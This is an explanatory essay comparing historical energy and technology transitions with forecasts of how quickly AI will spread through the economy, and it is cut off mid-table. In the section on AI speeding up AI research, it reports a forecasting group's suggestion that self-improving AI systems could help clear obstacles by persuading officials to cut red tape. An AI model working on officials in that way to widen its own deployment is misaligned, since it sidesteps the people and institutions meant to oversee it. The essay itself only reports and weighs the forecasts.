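In *The slow search for solutions*, Roger Fouquet reviewed changes of energy source in Britain between 1500 and 1920 by sector and by energy service (what people want the energy for, such as heat, light or transport). He found that the main economic incentive to change was the chance to provide a service more cheaply or better. New technologies often began with a few customers who would pay extra for some advantage, and their purchases supported the developers until the technology could compete with the established one.

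In Fouquet's *Historical energy transitions*, the fastest change in any one sector took thirty years. The price of the energy service was crucial, though a sudden rise in energy prices sometimes helped to start the process. A new technology could also find buyers at a higher price if it offered something they valued and could not get before. BC3's *World Economic History Congress* (2009), which summarises his findings, reports that in other cases unsolved technical or institutional problems delayed the change by decades or even centuries.

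Electric lighting spread fast in the United States because it met most of these conditions. It gave people light at the turn of a switch, without a flame. More efficient equipment, larger scale and experience kept cutting its cost, and demand grew so fast that companies had good reason to keep investing. The changes to whale oil lamps and to town gas lighting in Britain took between 75 and 126 years. Town gas also needed central works and a network under the streets, so the need for a network can't by itself explain why electric light spread so much faster.

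How fast a technology spreads also depends on who pays for it. Mansfield's results concern the adopter's cost, which can be small even when the technology requires enormous investment, provided that investors expect enough users to make their money back. Lighting companies, for example, had to find the money for generators and cables, while a household had to pay only for wiring and lamps.

Tractors are a well-known case of slow adoption in which the buyer bore the cost. American farmers took more than fifty years to switch from horses, and economists have often blamed obstacles such as lack of credit or knowledge. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether such obstacles were needed to explain the delay, using a standard growth model in which farmers choose the most profitable method and nothing prevents them from switching. The model still produced slow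 adoption between 1910 and 1960.

Tractors kept improving during those years, so an early one was a worse purchase than a later one. Wages mattered more, because working with horses took a lot of labour and became relatively unprofitable only when farm wages rose. The working paper version adds the prices of horses and mules, since a farmer who can buy them cheaply has less reason to buy a tractor.

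The study shows that slow adoption is weak evidence of irrational habits or sunk capital. It doesn't prove that credit and knowledge were unimportant, because a model without obstacles can reproduce the adoption curve even if real farmers faced them. Tractors, like the fuels that replaced firewood and the new factory layouts of the 1920s, saved labour and spread as labour became expensive.

### Whether newer technologies spread faster

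Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 major technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They measured the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention until a country takes it up. Unlike turnover time, this lag includes the formative phase and the technology's spread from one country to another.

Comin and Hobijn estimated each country's adoption lag from the shape of its usage curve, which rises steeply soon after adoption and then flattens. For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years. The average lag across all countries and technologies was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010.

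Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 18 percent. Most of the rest is a mixture that the data can't separate or explain. These percentages come from the two thirds of cases where the method gave a plausible and precise estimate. Countries with poor records or histories of war and upheaval were more likely to be excluded.

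For each decade later that a technology was invented, the time between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter, on average. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so cheap digital products can't be the whole explanation. Greene and colleagues found a similar trend in their data, and it persists when they control for unit cost, material use or lifetime, one at a time. They suggest trade and the exchange of knowledge between countries as possible reasons, but did not test them.

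Fink and colleagues extended the record to recent technologies. Their average lags are 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But electric cars took 37 years and solar power 56, so the acceleration is far from uniform. Oxygen steelmaking took 14 years, the same as personal computers, even though steelworks had to install new furnaces. It probably spread quickly because the buyers already made steel and knew what it would save them.

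The shortest lags, those for 4G, partly reflect how Fink and colleagues measured them. They date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype in 1973, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, so the 4G figure omits the formative phase that the other two include. Their data also end in 2023, so no country could show a 4G lag longer than 14 years. And they count the people who live within reach of a 4G network rather than those who use it.

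A technology can arrive in a country without being heavily used there. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that rich and poor countries have become more alike in how soon they adopt technologies, but less alike in how widely they eventually use them. Newer technologies seem to arrive sooner, but the evidence that societies come to depend on them sooner is weaker. The best example of faster dependence is mobile networks, which many poorer countries use at least as intensively as rich ones.

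### Predictors that do not depend on capital cost

Everett Rogers, who wrote the standard survey of diffusion research, called the field's neglect of failures the pro-innovation bias. The HATCH dataset has this bias too, because it includes only technologies that reached the market and left public records of their adoption.

Studies that sample only technologies that succeeded could make capital cost look less important than it is. An expensive technology may fail because no one will finance the first plants, and it would then be missing from the sample rather than counted as slow. The studies can therefore show fairly well what speeds up a successful technology, but they are poor evidence of how often costly projects fail.

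Even when a new technology needs hardly any equipment, the speed of adoption can vary widely. In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers adopted hybrid corn, which they could plant on the same land in place of their old seed. Farmers in some states switched much faster than those in others. Stokey explains that the differences depended on how much corn the average farm grew and how much better the hybrids were. Hybrids raised yields by about 20 percent, so a field that had produced 50 bushels gained 10, while one that had produced 20 gained only 4.

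Profitability therefore matters even when there is almost nothing to install. The effect of farm size may come from the effort of finding out about a new product, which is not a capital cost and is about the same for ten acres as for a hundred.

Lack of knowledge slows adoption in other ways. Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy?* reports that many potential users don't know enough about a new technology, and that they differ in how much risk they will take. They learn by watching other users or by hiring people who have worked with it. In Mansfield's formula, too, more of the holdouts adopt when more firms have already done so. Rogers found, in a qualitative survey of many studies, that people adopt an innovation faster if they can try it first, see others using it and fit it into their existing habits. Grubler and colleagues say that nobody has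 yet repeated this survey quantitatively.

The need to change other things at the same time partly overlaps with the need for capital. New roads and power lines cost money. Retraining staff and rewriting regulations do too, but a firm can't always speed these up by spending more. Market size also partly overlaps with capital, but the last users to adopt may hold out even when the product is free. Including the sector improved the fit in both Mansfield's study and Davies's, but its effect is harder to interpret, because an industry constant only shows that brewers, for example, were quicker than railways, not why.

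All of these would apply to software, but unit price and the wait for old equipment to wear out would matter much less. As a rough indication of the difference, the digital technologies in HATCH have a median turnover time of 17 years, about ten years shorter than the median for the whole dataset and less than a third of the figure for infrastructure. Buying devices and building networks presumably took up some of those 17 years, so a program that runs on machines people already own could spread faster, though it would still have to be worth learning to use.

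## Forecasts made from the energy record

A pattern in past data is useful for forecasting only if it continues. Three well-known forecasts based on the history of energy and electric power are now old enough to check: a 1979 model of the world's fuels, Smil's 2014 article on renewables and American gas, and Paul David's comparison of computers with electric motors.

### The 1979 model of world fuels

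In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market. Earlier researchers had found that when a new product replaces an old one, its market share usually follows a logistic curve once it reaches a few percent.

When more than two fuels compete, they can't all follow logistic curves, because their shares have to add up to 100 percent. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore put newer fuels on rising logistic curves and declining fuels on falling ones, and gave the remaining share to the oldest fuel still gaining share. If wood had 5 percent, coal 30, gas 15 and nuclear power 2, for example, oil would get the remaining 48. Eventually, growth in the newer fuels would make oil's share shrink at a nearly steady rate. Oil would then move to a falling logistic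 curve, and gas, the next-oldest fuel, would get the remainder.

The curves fitted the data from 1860 to 1974 almost perfectly. A new fuel needed about 100 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the world market. Wars and depressions changed how much energy people used but hardly affected each fuel's share, as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". The two researchers also tested the method by fitting it only to data from 1900 to 1920 and projecting forward to 1970, when the projection was off by about 7 percentage points.

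They projected that coal would fade quickly, that gas would dominate for the next 50 years, and that solar, geothermal and fusion would remain negligible over the same period. Nuclear power had only about 2 percent of the market, too little to fit a curve, so they assumed it would have 6 percent in 2000 and tried 10 percent as an alternative. Their curves for West Germany showed oil virtually disappearing by 2000, so they asked what cars would run on.

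*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared the model's projections with the world's actual fuel shares at the end of the century. The table's last column gives approximate 2025 shares, calculated from figures in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) and two reports on it: Evans and Nam's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (2026) and DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

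| Fuel | Projected share, about 2000 | Actual share, about 2000 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 28% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| Gas | 52% | 25% | 25% |

The projection for gas was too high by 27 percentage points, and the projections for coal and oil together were too low by the same amount. The errors match because the model calculated gas's share as the remainder after the other sources. Coal and oil were on falling curves and nuclear power was still small, so the forecast of a gas age depended on people giving up coal and oil on schedule.

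The three fossil fuels had about 87 percent of the market in 2000, leaving 13 percent for everything else, so the assumption of 6 percent for nuclear power may have been about right for that year. But nuclear's share was supposed to keep growing, and at the model's usual pace it would have reached about 13 percent by 2018. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis 2024) puts the 2018 share at 4.6 percent.

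Devezas and colleagues find that most fuel shares stopped changing much in the mid-1980s. They quote Smil's explanation, from 2000, that many forces had begun reshaping the energy system after 1973, including the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had concluded that the oil price rises of 1973 were not enough to change the rates of substitution, because earlier price changes had not changed them.

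Modis dates the first deviations from the model to the mid-1960s, more than a decade before it came out. He checked a version Marchetti published in 1987 and found that only oil had roughly followed its curve. The other fuels had moved further from their curves, although supporters had expected them to return.

Later researchers tried to fix the model by redefining the competing energy sources. Devezas and colleagues combined oil with gas and counted energy savings as another fuel. Modis combined oil with coal, and gas with hydroelectric power. Both changes restored fairly regular curves, but because two incompatible groupings can do this, a good fit is weak evidence that either will forecast well.

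Modis's version has already proved wrong about renewables other than hydroelectric power. Using data up to 2017, he projected that they would supply 1.6 percent of the world's energy in 2025 and overtake nuclear power in the 2030s. Solar and wind alone supplied about twice that share in 2025, even counting only the electricity they produce. They now generate almost twice as much electricity as nuclear power.

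### Solar and wind on Smil's clock

In 2014 Smil wrote in Scientific American that renewables were not taking off any faster than earlier fuels had, and that there was "no technical or financial reason" to expect them to. He was replying to very optimistic forecasts, such as the energy advocate Amory Lovins's 1976 claim that small, decentralised renewable sources would supply a third of America's energy by 2000. In 2011 renewables of every kind supplied only 9.4 percent, and most of that came from dams and wood.

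Since then, solar power has grown much faster than Smil expected. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* reports that the world's solar panels generated 256 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2015, 1,333 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2025. Solar and wind met 99 percent of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, and generation from fossil fuels fell slightly. According to the Energy Institute, solar supplies 8.7 percent of the world's electricity and wind 8.4 percent, about 17 percent in all.

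Ember, an energy think tank, also finds that renewables generated more electricity than coal in 2025, with 33.8 percent of the total against 33.0. Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) still has coal very slightly ahead. In both estimates, about half of the renewable total comes from hydroelectric dams and other sources besides solar and wind.

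The figures for primary energy are very different. Coal use reached a record 166 exajoules in 2025, and Evans and Nam report that oil, gas and nuclear power also set records. Fossil fuels' share of the world's energy fell by less than 5 percentage points in almost forty years, from 91 percent in 1986 to 86.2 percent in 2025.

Smil starts timing a fuel when it reaches 5 percent of supply. Solar and wind passed that level years ago or have yet to reach it, depending on the measure. The dates below are estimates that assume output from the two sources keeps growing at its average rate over the past decade, when it rose fivefold.

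| Measure | Solar and wind, 2025 | Year they reach 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of electricity | 17% | about 2016 |
| Share of primary energy, counting the fuel a power station would have burned | 7–8% | about 2022 or 2023 |
| Share of primary energy, counting only the electricity | just over 3% | about 2028 |

The middle row assumes that a power station turns 40 percent of its fuel into electricity. This is probably the fairest comparison with coal and oil, because much of the energy in those fuels becomes waste heat. Evans and Nam explain that the Energy Institute used a similar method until 2024, then switched to counting only the electricity. However, Smil timed single fuels, and solar and wind are each still below 5 percent of primary energy by either method.

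Solar and wind grew from 5 to 10 percent of electricity in about five years and reached 15 percent after about eight. By Smil's figures, coal took 15 years to grow from 5 to 10 percent of the world's fuel supply and 25 to reach 15 percent, while gas took 20 and 30. But electricity is a smaller market than energy as a whole, and solar and wind can use the existing grid.

Growth rates are a better comparison because the accounting convention hardly affects them. Counting solar and wind at two and a half times their electrical output raises their share in every year but leaves its growth rate about the same. Over the past decade, the ratio of solar and wind to all other energy rose by about 15 percent a year, compared with about 5 percent a year for coal between 1840 and 1900. Smil's statement that renewables would rise no faster than earlier fuels has therefore turned out wrong for solar and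 wind, even by the measure that gives them a very small share.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic give a reason not to extend this growth rate far. They found that a new energy source often grows very fast at first, while outside money supports it, then slows when it has 2 or 3 percent of the market and has to cover its own costs. Solar and wind are now at about that share by the strictest count. In electricity, they have passed it without slowing much. Solar output rose 30 percent in 2025, its fastest growth in eight years.

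Smil allowed that the pace could change if someone found a truly cheap way to store wind and solar power, and this may be happening. Ember reports that battery costs fell by 20 percent in 2024 and 45 percent in 2025, and that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14 percent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours.

Electric cars show a similar gap between new equipment and equipment in use. According to the IEA, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric, but electric cars made up only about 4 percent of cars on the road. Petrol and diesel use in China has fallen for two years, according to the Energy Institute, yet world oil consumption grew by 1.3 percent in 2025.

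Smil's forecast for the whole energy system has therefore held up well, but he underestimated how fast the new sources would grow. He was also right that owners would be reluctant to abandon coal-fired power stations. China got 22 percent of its electricity from solar and wind in 2025, but its coal consumption was flat. It had built the solar and wind plants mostly to meet growing demand.

### American gas and coal

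Smil also predicted that gas use would take "another decade or two" to overwhelm coal consumption in the United States, but he didn't define "overwhelm". Gas passed coal in electricity generation in 2016, two years after he wrote, and by 2023 it generated more than twice as much electricity as coal. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* concludes that gas did overwhelm coal in electricity, at the short end of his range. That seems fair, and it makes this the most accurate of his dated predictions here.

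Most forecasters had missed the steep fall in gas prices that caused the change. Skeptical Science attributes the fall to hydraulic fracturing and horizontal drilling in the late 2000s, when many utilities were still trying to build coal plants. Smil was writing after prices dropped and had already seen American coal use fall by 20 percent between 2001 and 2012. He had to judge how long a trend already under way would take, which is easier than predicting when one will start.

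Gas has not permanently displaced coal. American gas prices rose by 50 percent in 2025, so power companies switched back to coal where they could, and the country's coal consumption rose by 10 percent. They could switch within a year because some coal plants remained.

### Computers and the dynamo

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David suggested in a 1990 article that people were looking for productivity gains from computers too early, as if they had looked for gains from electric motors before the 1920s.

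He set out the comparison in more detail in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Computers provided an estimated 0.56 percent of the service that U.S. firms got from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Electricity's share of factory power had risen from about 5 percent in 1899 to 11 percent in 1904, so by the late 1980s computers had spread roughly as far as electric motors had at the start of the century. David also showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after its diffusion passes the halfway point.

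Some economists objected that computers were becoming cheaper much faster than electricity had. David replied that faster processors did not speed up office work by the same amount, partly because new software used up much of the extra power. More importantly, he thought the pace of the transition depended on how hard it was to change everything around the machine, and cheaper computers did little to make that easier.

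Productivity growth surged soon afterwards. *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (Fernald and Wang, 2015) reports that output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and more than twice as fast between 1995 and 2003. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the information technology era in 1971 and the electric era in 1894. From those dates, productivity growth sped up after 24 years with computers and after 21 to 25 years with electricity, depending on whether the electric revival began in 1915 or 1919. The two lags are very close, but they would not be if the computer era were counted from the first commercial computers of the 1950s.

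The reasons for the surge fit David's account less well. In the late 1990s, industries that made information technology were 5 percent of the economy, yet they contributed more than half the growth in total factor productivity. Much of this came from making better hardware, especially chips, and didn't require other firms to reorganise. The productivity surge associated with electrification in the 1920s, by contrast, extended across nearly all of manufacturing.

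The next few years fit David's account better. Gordon (2004), in *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation*, finds that American productivity grew considerably faster in 2000–2003 than in the boom years of 1995–2000. Fernald and Wang trace a burst of growth in the early 2000s to industries that used computers heavily, such as wholesale trade and telecommunications. They think these firms had spent years changing how they worked before the benefits appeared in the statistics, which is close to what David describes in factories.

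But by the mid-2000s productivity was growing at about its old rate again. The slowdown began before the financial crisis and was concentrated in the industries that made computers or relied on them most. Fernald and Wang suggest that firms had already made the most valuable changes. Retailers, for example, had largely reorganised by the early 2000s.

The gains from the surge lasted after growth slowed. An extra 1.5 percentage points a year for eight years leaves output per hour about 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. But a forecast that computers would permanently raise the growth rate would have been wrong.

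In the 2000 paper, David wrote that the comparison justified patience but could not predict whether productivity growth would rise or how quickly computers would spread. About five years into the surge in productivity growth, he still said it was too early to tell whether the improvement was more than temporary. The benefits arrived late, as his analogy implied, but nothing in it indicated that growth would slow again within a decade.

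### What three forecasts can show

Three forecasts are too few to give a success rate, and people remember these three partly because they were bold or turned out well. They also aren't independent, because Marchetti and Smil relied on the same history of wood, coal, oil and gas.

The forecasts erred in different directions. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected coal and oil to give way much sooner than they did, while Smil underestimated solar and wind. David was roughly right about the delay, but his comparison would have misled anyone who used it to predict how long the surge would last. No simple correction, such as halving every estimate based on energy history, would therefore have improved all three.

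Other energy forecasters of the time did poorly too. Jonathan Koomey of Berkeley Lab reviewed long-range American forecasts from 1950 to 1980 and found that most predicted too much energy use and that forecasters were too sure of themselves. They failed to foresee how much the country would improve its energy efficiency after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Marchetti and Nakicenovic made a related mistake by assuming that a century of steady substitution would continue despite the embargoes.

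The most accurate predictions were broad ones about delay, which said that the world would still run mostly on fossil fuels and that computers would take decades to raise productivity. The least accurate gave a particular technology a fixed rate of growth or decline, even when they were based on a century of data. Energy history is therefore better evidence that AI's economic effects could lag behind its invention than evidence of how many years the lag would last.

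## The argument applied to AI

The best-known writers who apply this history to AI argue from engines and factories and say little about the market shares of coal and oil. They all expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, but they give different reasons for the delay, so an objection that refutes one version of the argument may not refute another.

### Crawford, Hanson, and Narayanan and Kapoor

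In a 2024 essay, Jason Crawford, who writes Roots of Progress, compared AI to the steam engine. He had heard the economist Tyler Cowen predict that AI would raise growth a great deal, but later than most people in the field expect. Crawford thought the history of engines supported Cowen. Inventors had to make engines stronger and more reliable and adapt them to one use after another, and customers had to redesign whole systems around them. AI seemed to him to be at a similar stage. It could help programmers and draw pictures, but it had little memory, could hardly plan or check a fact, and was too unreliable for many jobs.

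Crawford thinks AI could open an age of double-digit economic growth, a change comparable to the rise of farming or industry. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so if AI takes decades, as he guesses, it would be by far the quickest change of this kind.

In Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AI will pay off slowly because general-purpose technologies (the "GPT" of his title) do. Steam, electricity and personal computers paid off only after firms had reorganised their work and made complementary investments. During the dot-com boom, enthusiasts said the internet had made such lessons obsolete, and Hanson thinks the economists who disagreed were basically right. He also counts four joint booms in share prices and enthusiasm for automation since 1900. Three ended in about 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects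 the current one to end soon.

Hanson writes that he hasn't followed the technical details this time and doesn't need to. His forecast therefore relies most purely on a reference class, and almost nothing an AI system did in a laboratory would change it. His test is clear: whether AI's effects are large enough to show up in GDP growth or in the share of people who work. This is a demanding standard, since by Crafts's estimates steam was adding only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth sixty years after Watt's patent.

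Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most detailed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, and that people should not think of it as a separate species. Their main historical parallel is the electrification of factories. They divide the path from research to economic effect into stages, which Narayanan laid out in slides on the essay.

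| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of whether it helps its users | An impressive ability may not be a reliable one |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
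| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress at the early stages also depends on feedback from the later ones, because developers need to see how a product fails in real use before they can improve it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers couldn't let an unfinished car practise freely on public roads. Safety concerns also slow adoption. The essay cites a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

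### What Narayanan and Kapoor clarified later

Some readers took a disappointing model release in 2025 as support for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a misunderstanding in a September guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly, so the quality of a new model should not change anyone's view of the thesis. They describe the thesis as a weak claim about cause and effect, that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it and that many limits on deployment lie outside the technology.

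They argue that the thesis holds even for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, because improving a system's technical design can't remove the bottlenecks outside it. In a footnote to the guide, however, they concede that the whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this is more likely if developers achieve such a loop. Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that the framework was correct and useful unless or until there was a discontinuity (*What will be left for us to work on?*).

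The argument from slow diffusion also has limits when applied to misuse, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. They wrote in May 2026 that it applies to jobs and productivity, but that slow diffusion gives little protection against an attacker, who doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the economic claim that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities would.

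Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slow diffusion even if their predictions about AI's abilities are wrong. In their 2025 essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It concedes that the room for improvement may be small, but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, since human forecasters have kept improving with new methods and tools.

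### Smil on computing

Smil treats computers differently from power stations. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* he writes that the number of components on a chip came to double about every 18 months. He gives the growth rate as 46 percent a year, which is the continuously compounded rate; the year-on-year increase is 59 percent. Most of the other improvements he measured were between 1.5 and 3 percent a year. American corn yields have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950, the efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century, and the efficiency of indoor lighting rose by 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014. The "curse" is that people used to chips expect similar progress everywhere else.

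These rates measure improvement, not adoption. American firms adopted computers more slowly than electric power, although computers got cheaper much faster. But citing Smil as evidence that AI itself will improve slowly contradicts his own figures.

In *Innovation with grains of salt*, an essay for the Swiss bank Pictet, Smil does not expect large language models to transform society, crime or politics. He calls computing the most important exception to the rule that technical progress has not been speeding up. But he points out that people still make electricity with steam turbogenerators, primary steel in blast furnaces and cement in rotary kilns, and concludes that the world of 2024 is a version of the world of 1974. He also invites readers to list what matters most and ask what AI will do about it in five or ten years. His own list is the elimination of nuclear weapons, the economic development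 of Africa and the end of malnutrition.

That is a very hard test. Electric power would have failed it in the 1890s, yet it later changed most of the economy. The list is a fair answer to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Smil quotes as saying that AI will save the world, but it isn't a good way to estimate how soon AI will affect output or jobs.

Smil returns to the subject in his book *Speed*. According to Dialogue Review's *Faster, faster!*, information technology, and AI in particular, may be an outlier in his account. Smil also asks how long the exception can last as populations grow more slowly and organisations become more complex. His position is consistent, but it only partly supports the argument about AI, because his best evidence of slowness comes from furnaces, crops and engines, while much of AI's current work is in offices.

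### Software that needs no new wires

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, accepts that steam and electricity took decades. Hanson quotes him as expecting generative AI's effects sooner, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives similar reasons for AI's rapid uptake. AI runs on digital equipment people already have, and they can type or speak to it without special training.

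On Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that adding economic value takes much more than making AI available, and that many who have tried have found it hard. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point by distinguishing deployment, which is the release of a new ability, from diffusion, which is its spread into use. A company can release an ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the economic effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In the 1990s, many households went years without the internet because they could not afford a computer, and by the time they bought one they had often practised at work or at a friend's house. AI users get access first and have to learn afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

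"Slightly" seems too low. In American factories, the cost of power supply, buildings and machines probably accounted for more than half of the delay after about 1900. The Anthropic report mentions that electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, but that delay was mostly due to a lack of power lines, and most AI users already have the equivalent connection. (Suppliers of AI still need much new equipment, but users don't pay for it up front.) McAfee's objection is strong where access was the main obstacle, but much weaker for changes like the new factory layouts of the 1920s, which were delayed by the need for redesign as well as for power.

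### Cautious adopters and bold ones

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a few years, also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at the most cautious institutions. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire technicians and train its staff. A doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan for mistakes without any of this, and one member of the group, a doctor in California, reports that he and his colleagues do so regularly. The group thinks the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that the most important of these are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military.

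Narayanan and Kapoor respond that much of doctors' use of AI is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes, and that malpractice law and professional codes still restrain the rest. Both sides are probably right about these doctors. Individuals can adopt a tool quickly without their employer changing anything, just as factory owners fitted electric motors to the old line shafts.

Bold adopters set the pace for a whole economy only if they take business from cautious ones. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' sympathetic analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises this possibility, citing Uber's disregard of taxi laws. Something similar happened with North Carolina's new cotton mills, but their switch to electricity still took about two decades. A software start-up can open much faster than a cotton mill, but it still has to win over its rivals' customers, and in medicine or law it may need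 a licence first.

### Agents that do the integrating

In earlier transitions, people did all the work of adopting a new technology, such as redesigning factories and rearranging jobs, so progress depended on how many people could do this work and how quickly they learned. Some of Crawford's readers replied that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could eventually do it instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a central disagreement among forecasters. If AI systems can solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies may not be a good guide to how quickly AI will spread.

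A related reply is that the speed of adoption depends on whether AI assists workers or replaces them. Illustrators may spend years learning to work well with new software, but a client who used to commission drawings can switch to an image generator in an evening.

The energy record gives this objection some support. Past replacements were quick when the new device worked with what people already had, as new locomotives did with the existing track. An AI system that could take over a whole job would be a similar replacement, because it could fit into the procedures and management that offices already have for workers. Factory owners were slow to adopt electric motors because a motor on the old shaft saved them very little. Firms would not have that reason to delay adopting an AI agent if it saved a large part of a salary without any redesign.

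The objection therefore depends on how much of a job agents can do, and their abilities grew quickly in 2026. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized the report because the supposedly single prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code, but they accepted that agents can work nearly alone for very long periods on certain kinds of task. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Oliviahelens's critique of Narayanan and Kapoor from the same month, also cites new mathematical proofs, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

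Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can verify every step. Most office work has no such checker. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor find that writing code was never the main bottleneck for software engineers. People still have to decide what to build, verify it and answer for it, which requires a deep understanding of the code and the business. Agents may well learn to make these decisions and gain that understanding. But a more capable model doesn't change whom a customer or a court can hold responsible for the result.

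Other obstacles also lie outside the firm. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, compliance, old computer systems and political opposition among the reasons deployment takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

Agents also need to know how a firm works before they can reorganise it. According to Second Thoughts, Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay observes that much of this knowledge is tacit and unwritten. Privacy and security concerns may also keep some of the written knowledge out of training data.

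Self-integrating AI would remove the shortage of people who know how to install the technology, the kind of shortage that helped delay factory electrification in its early years. It would do less to reduce delays over permission and liability. If agents become good enough, lightly regulated office work will probably change quickly, while hospitals, courts and utilities change much more slowly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

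In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that people may soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, and he expects the resulting loop to transform the economy completely. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected this loop to begin within two to ten years. It argues that slow diffusion hardly applies inside AI companies, because their staff are skilled users and face little regulation. It adds that the resulting systems could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

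AI already does some of the work of building AI. Oliviahelens writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90 percent of its own code. In August 2026, however, Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The two claims are compatible because agents can speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the direction.

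The usual reply is that faster research does not mean faster adoption. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a complaint by the trading firm Citadel Securities that commentators conflate the two. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, regard generative AI as both a general-purpose technology and, like the compound microscope, an invention that makes research more productive. They find this encouraging for the eventual level of productivity, but how fast productivity grows will depend on how long integration takes, and in the past it has taken a long time.

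The self-improvement objection applies more to some past delays than to others. Steam spread slowly mainly because the engines weren't good enough, and faster research would have shortened that delay. Steam is Crawford's main example, so his is the example that self-improving AI would undermine most, and some of the weaknesses in AI that he listed in 2024 are already much less serious. But electric motors worked well for decades before most factories reorganised around them. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument rests on that case, so it withstands the objection better.

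The argument needs some qualification for AI, because improvement in the technology affects adoption indirectly. A better system gives its buyer more reason to change and may need less redesign around it. But rapid improvement can also persuade buyers to wait, as Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest it did with computers. The net effect is hard to predict, and there is no precedent among earlier general-purpose technologies for one that improves itself.

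### Choosing a reference class

People who agree on all the history can still disagree about AI if they compare it with different things. The rows below use different measures, so they show only roughly how much the answers differ.

| Reference class | Example | Time taken |
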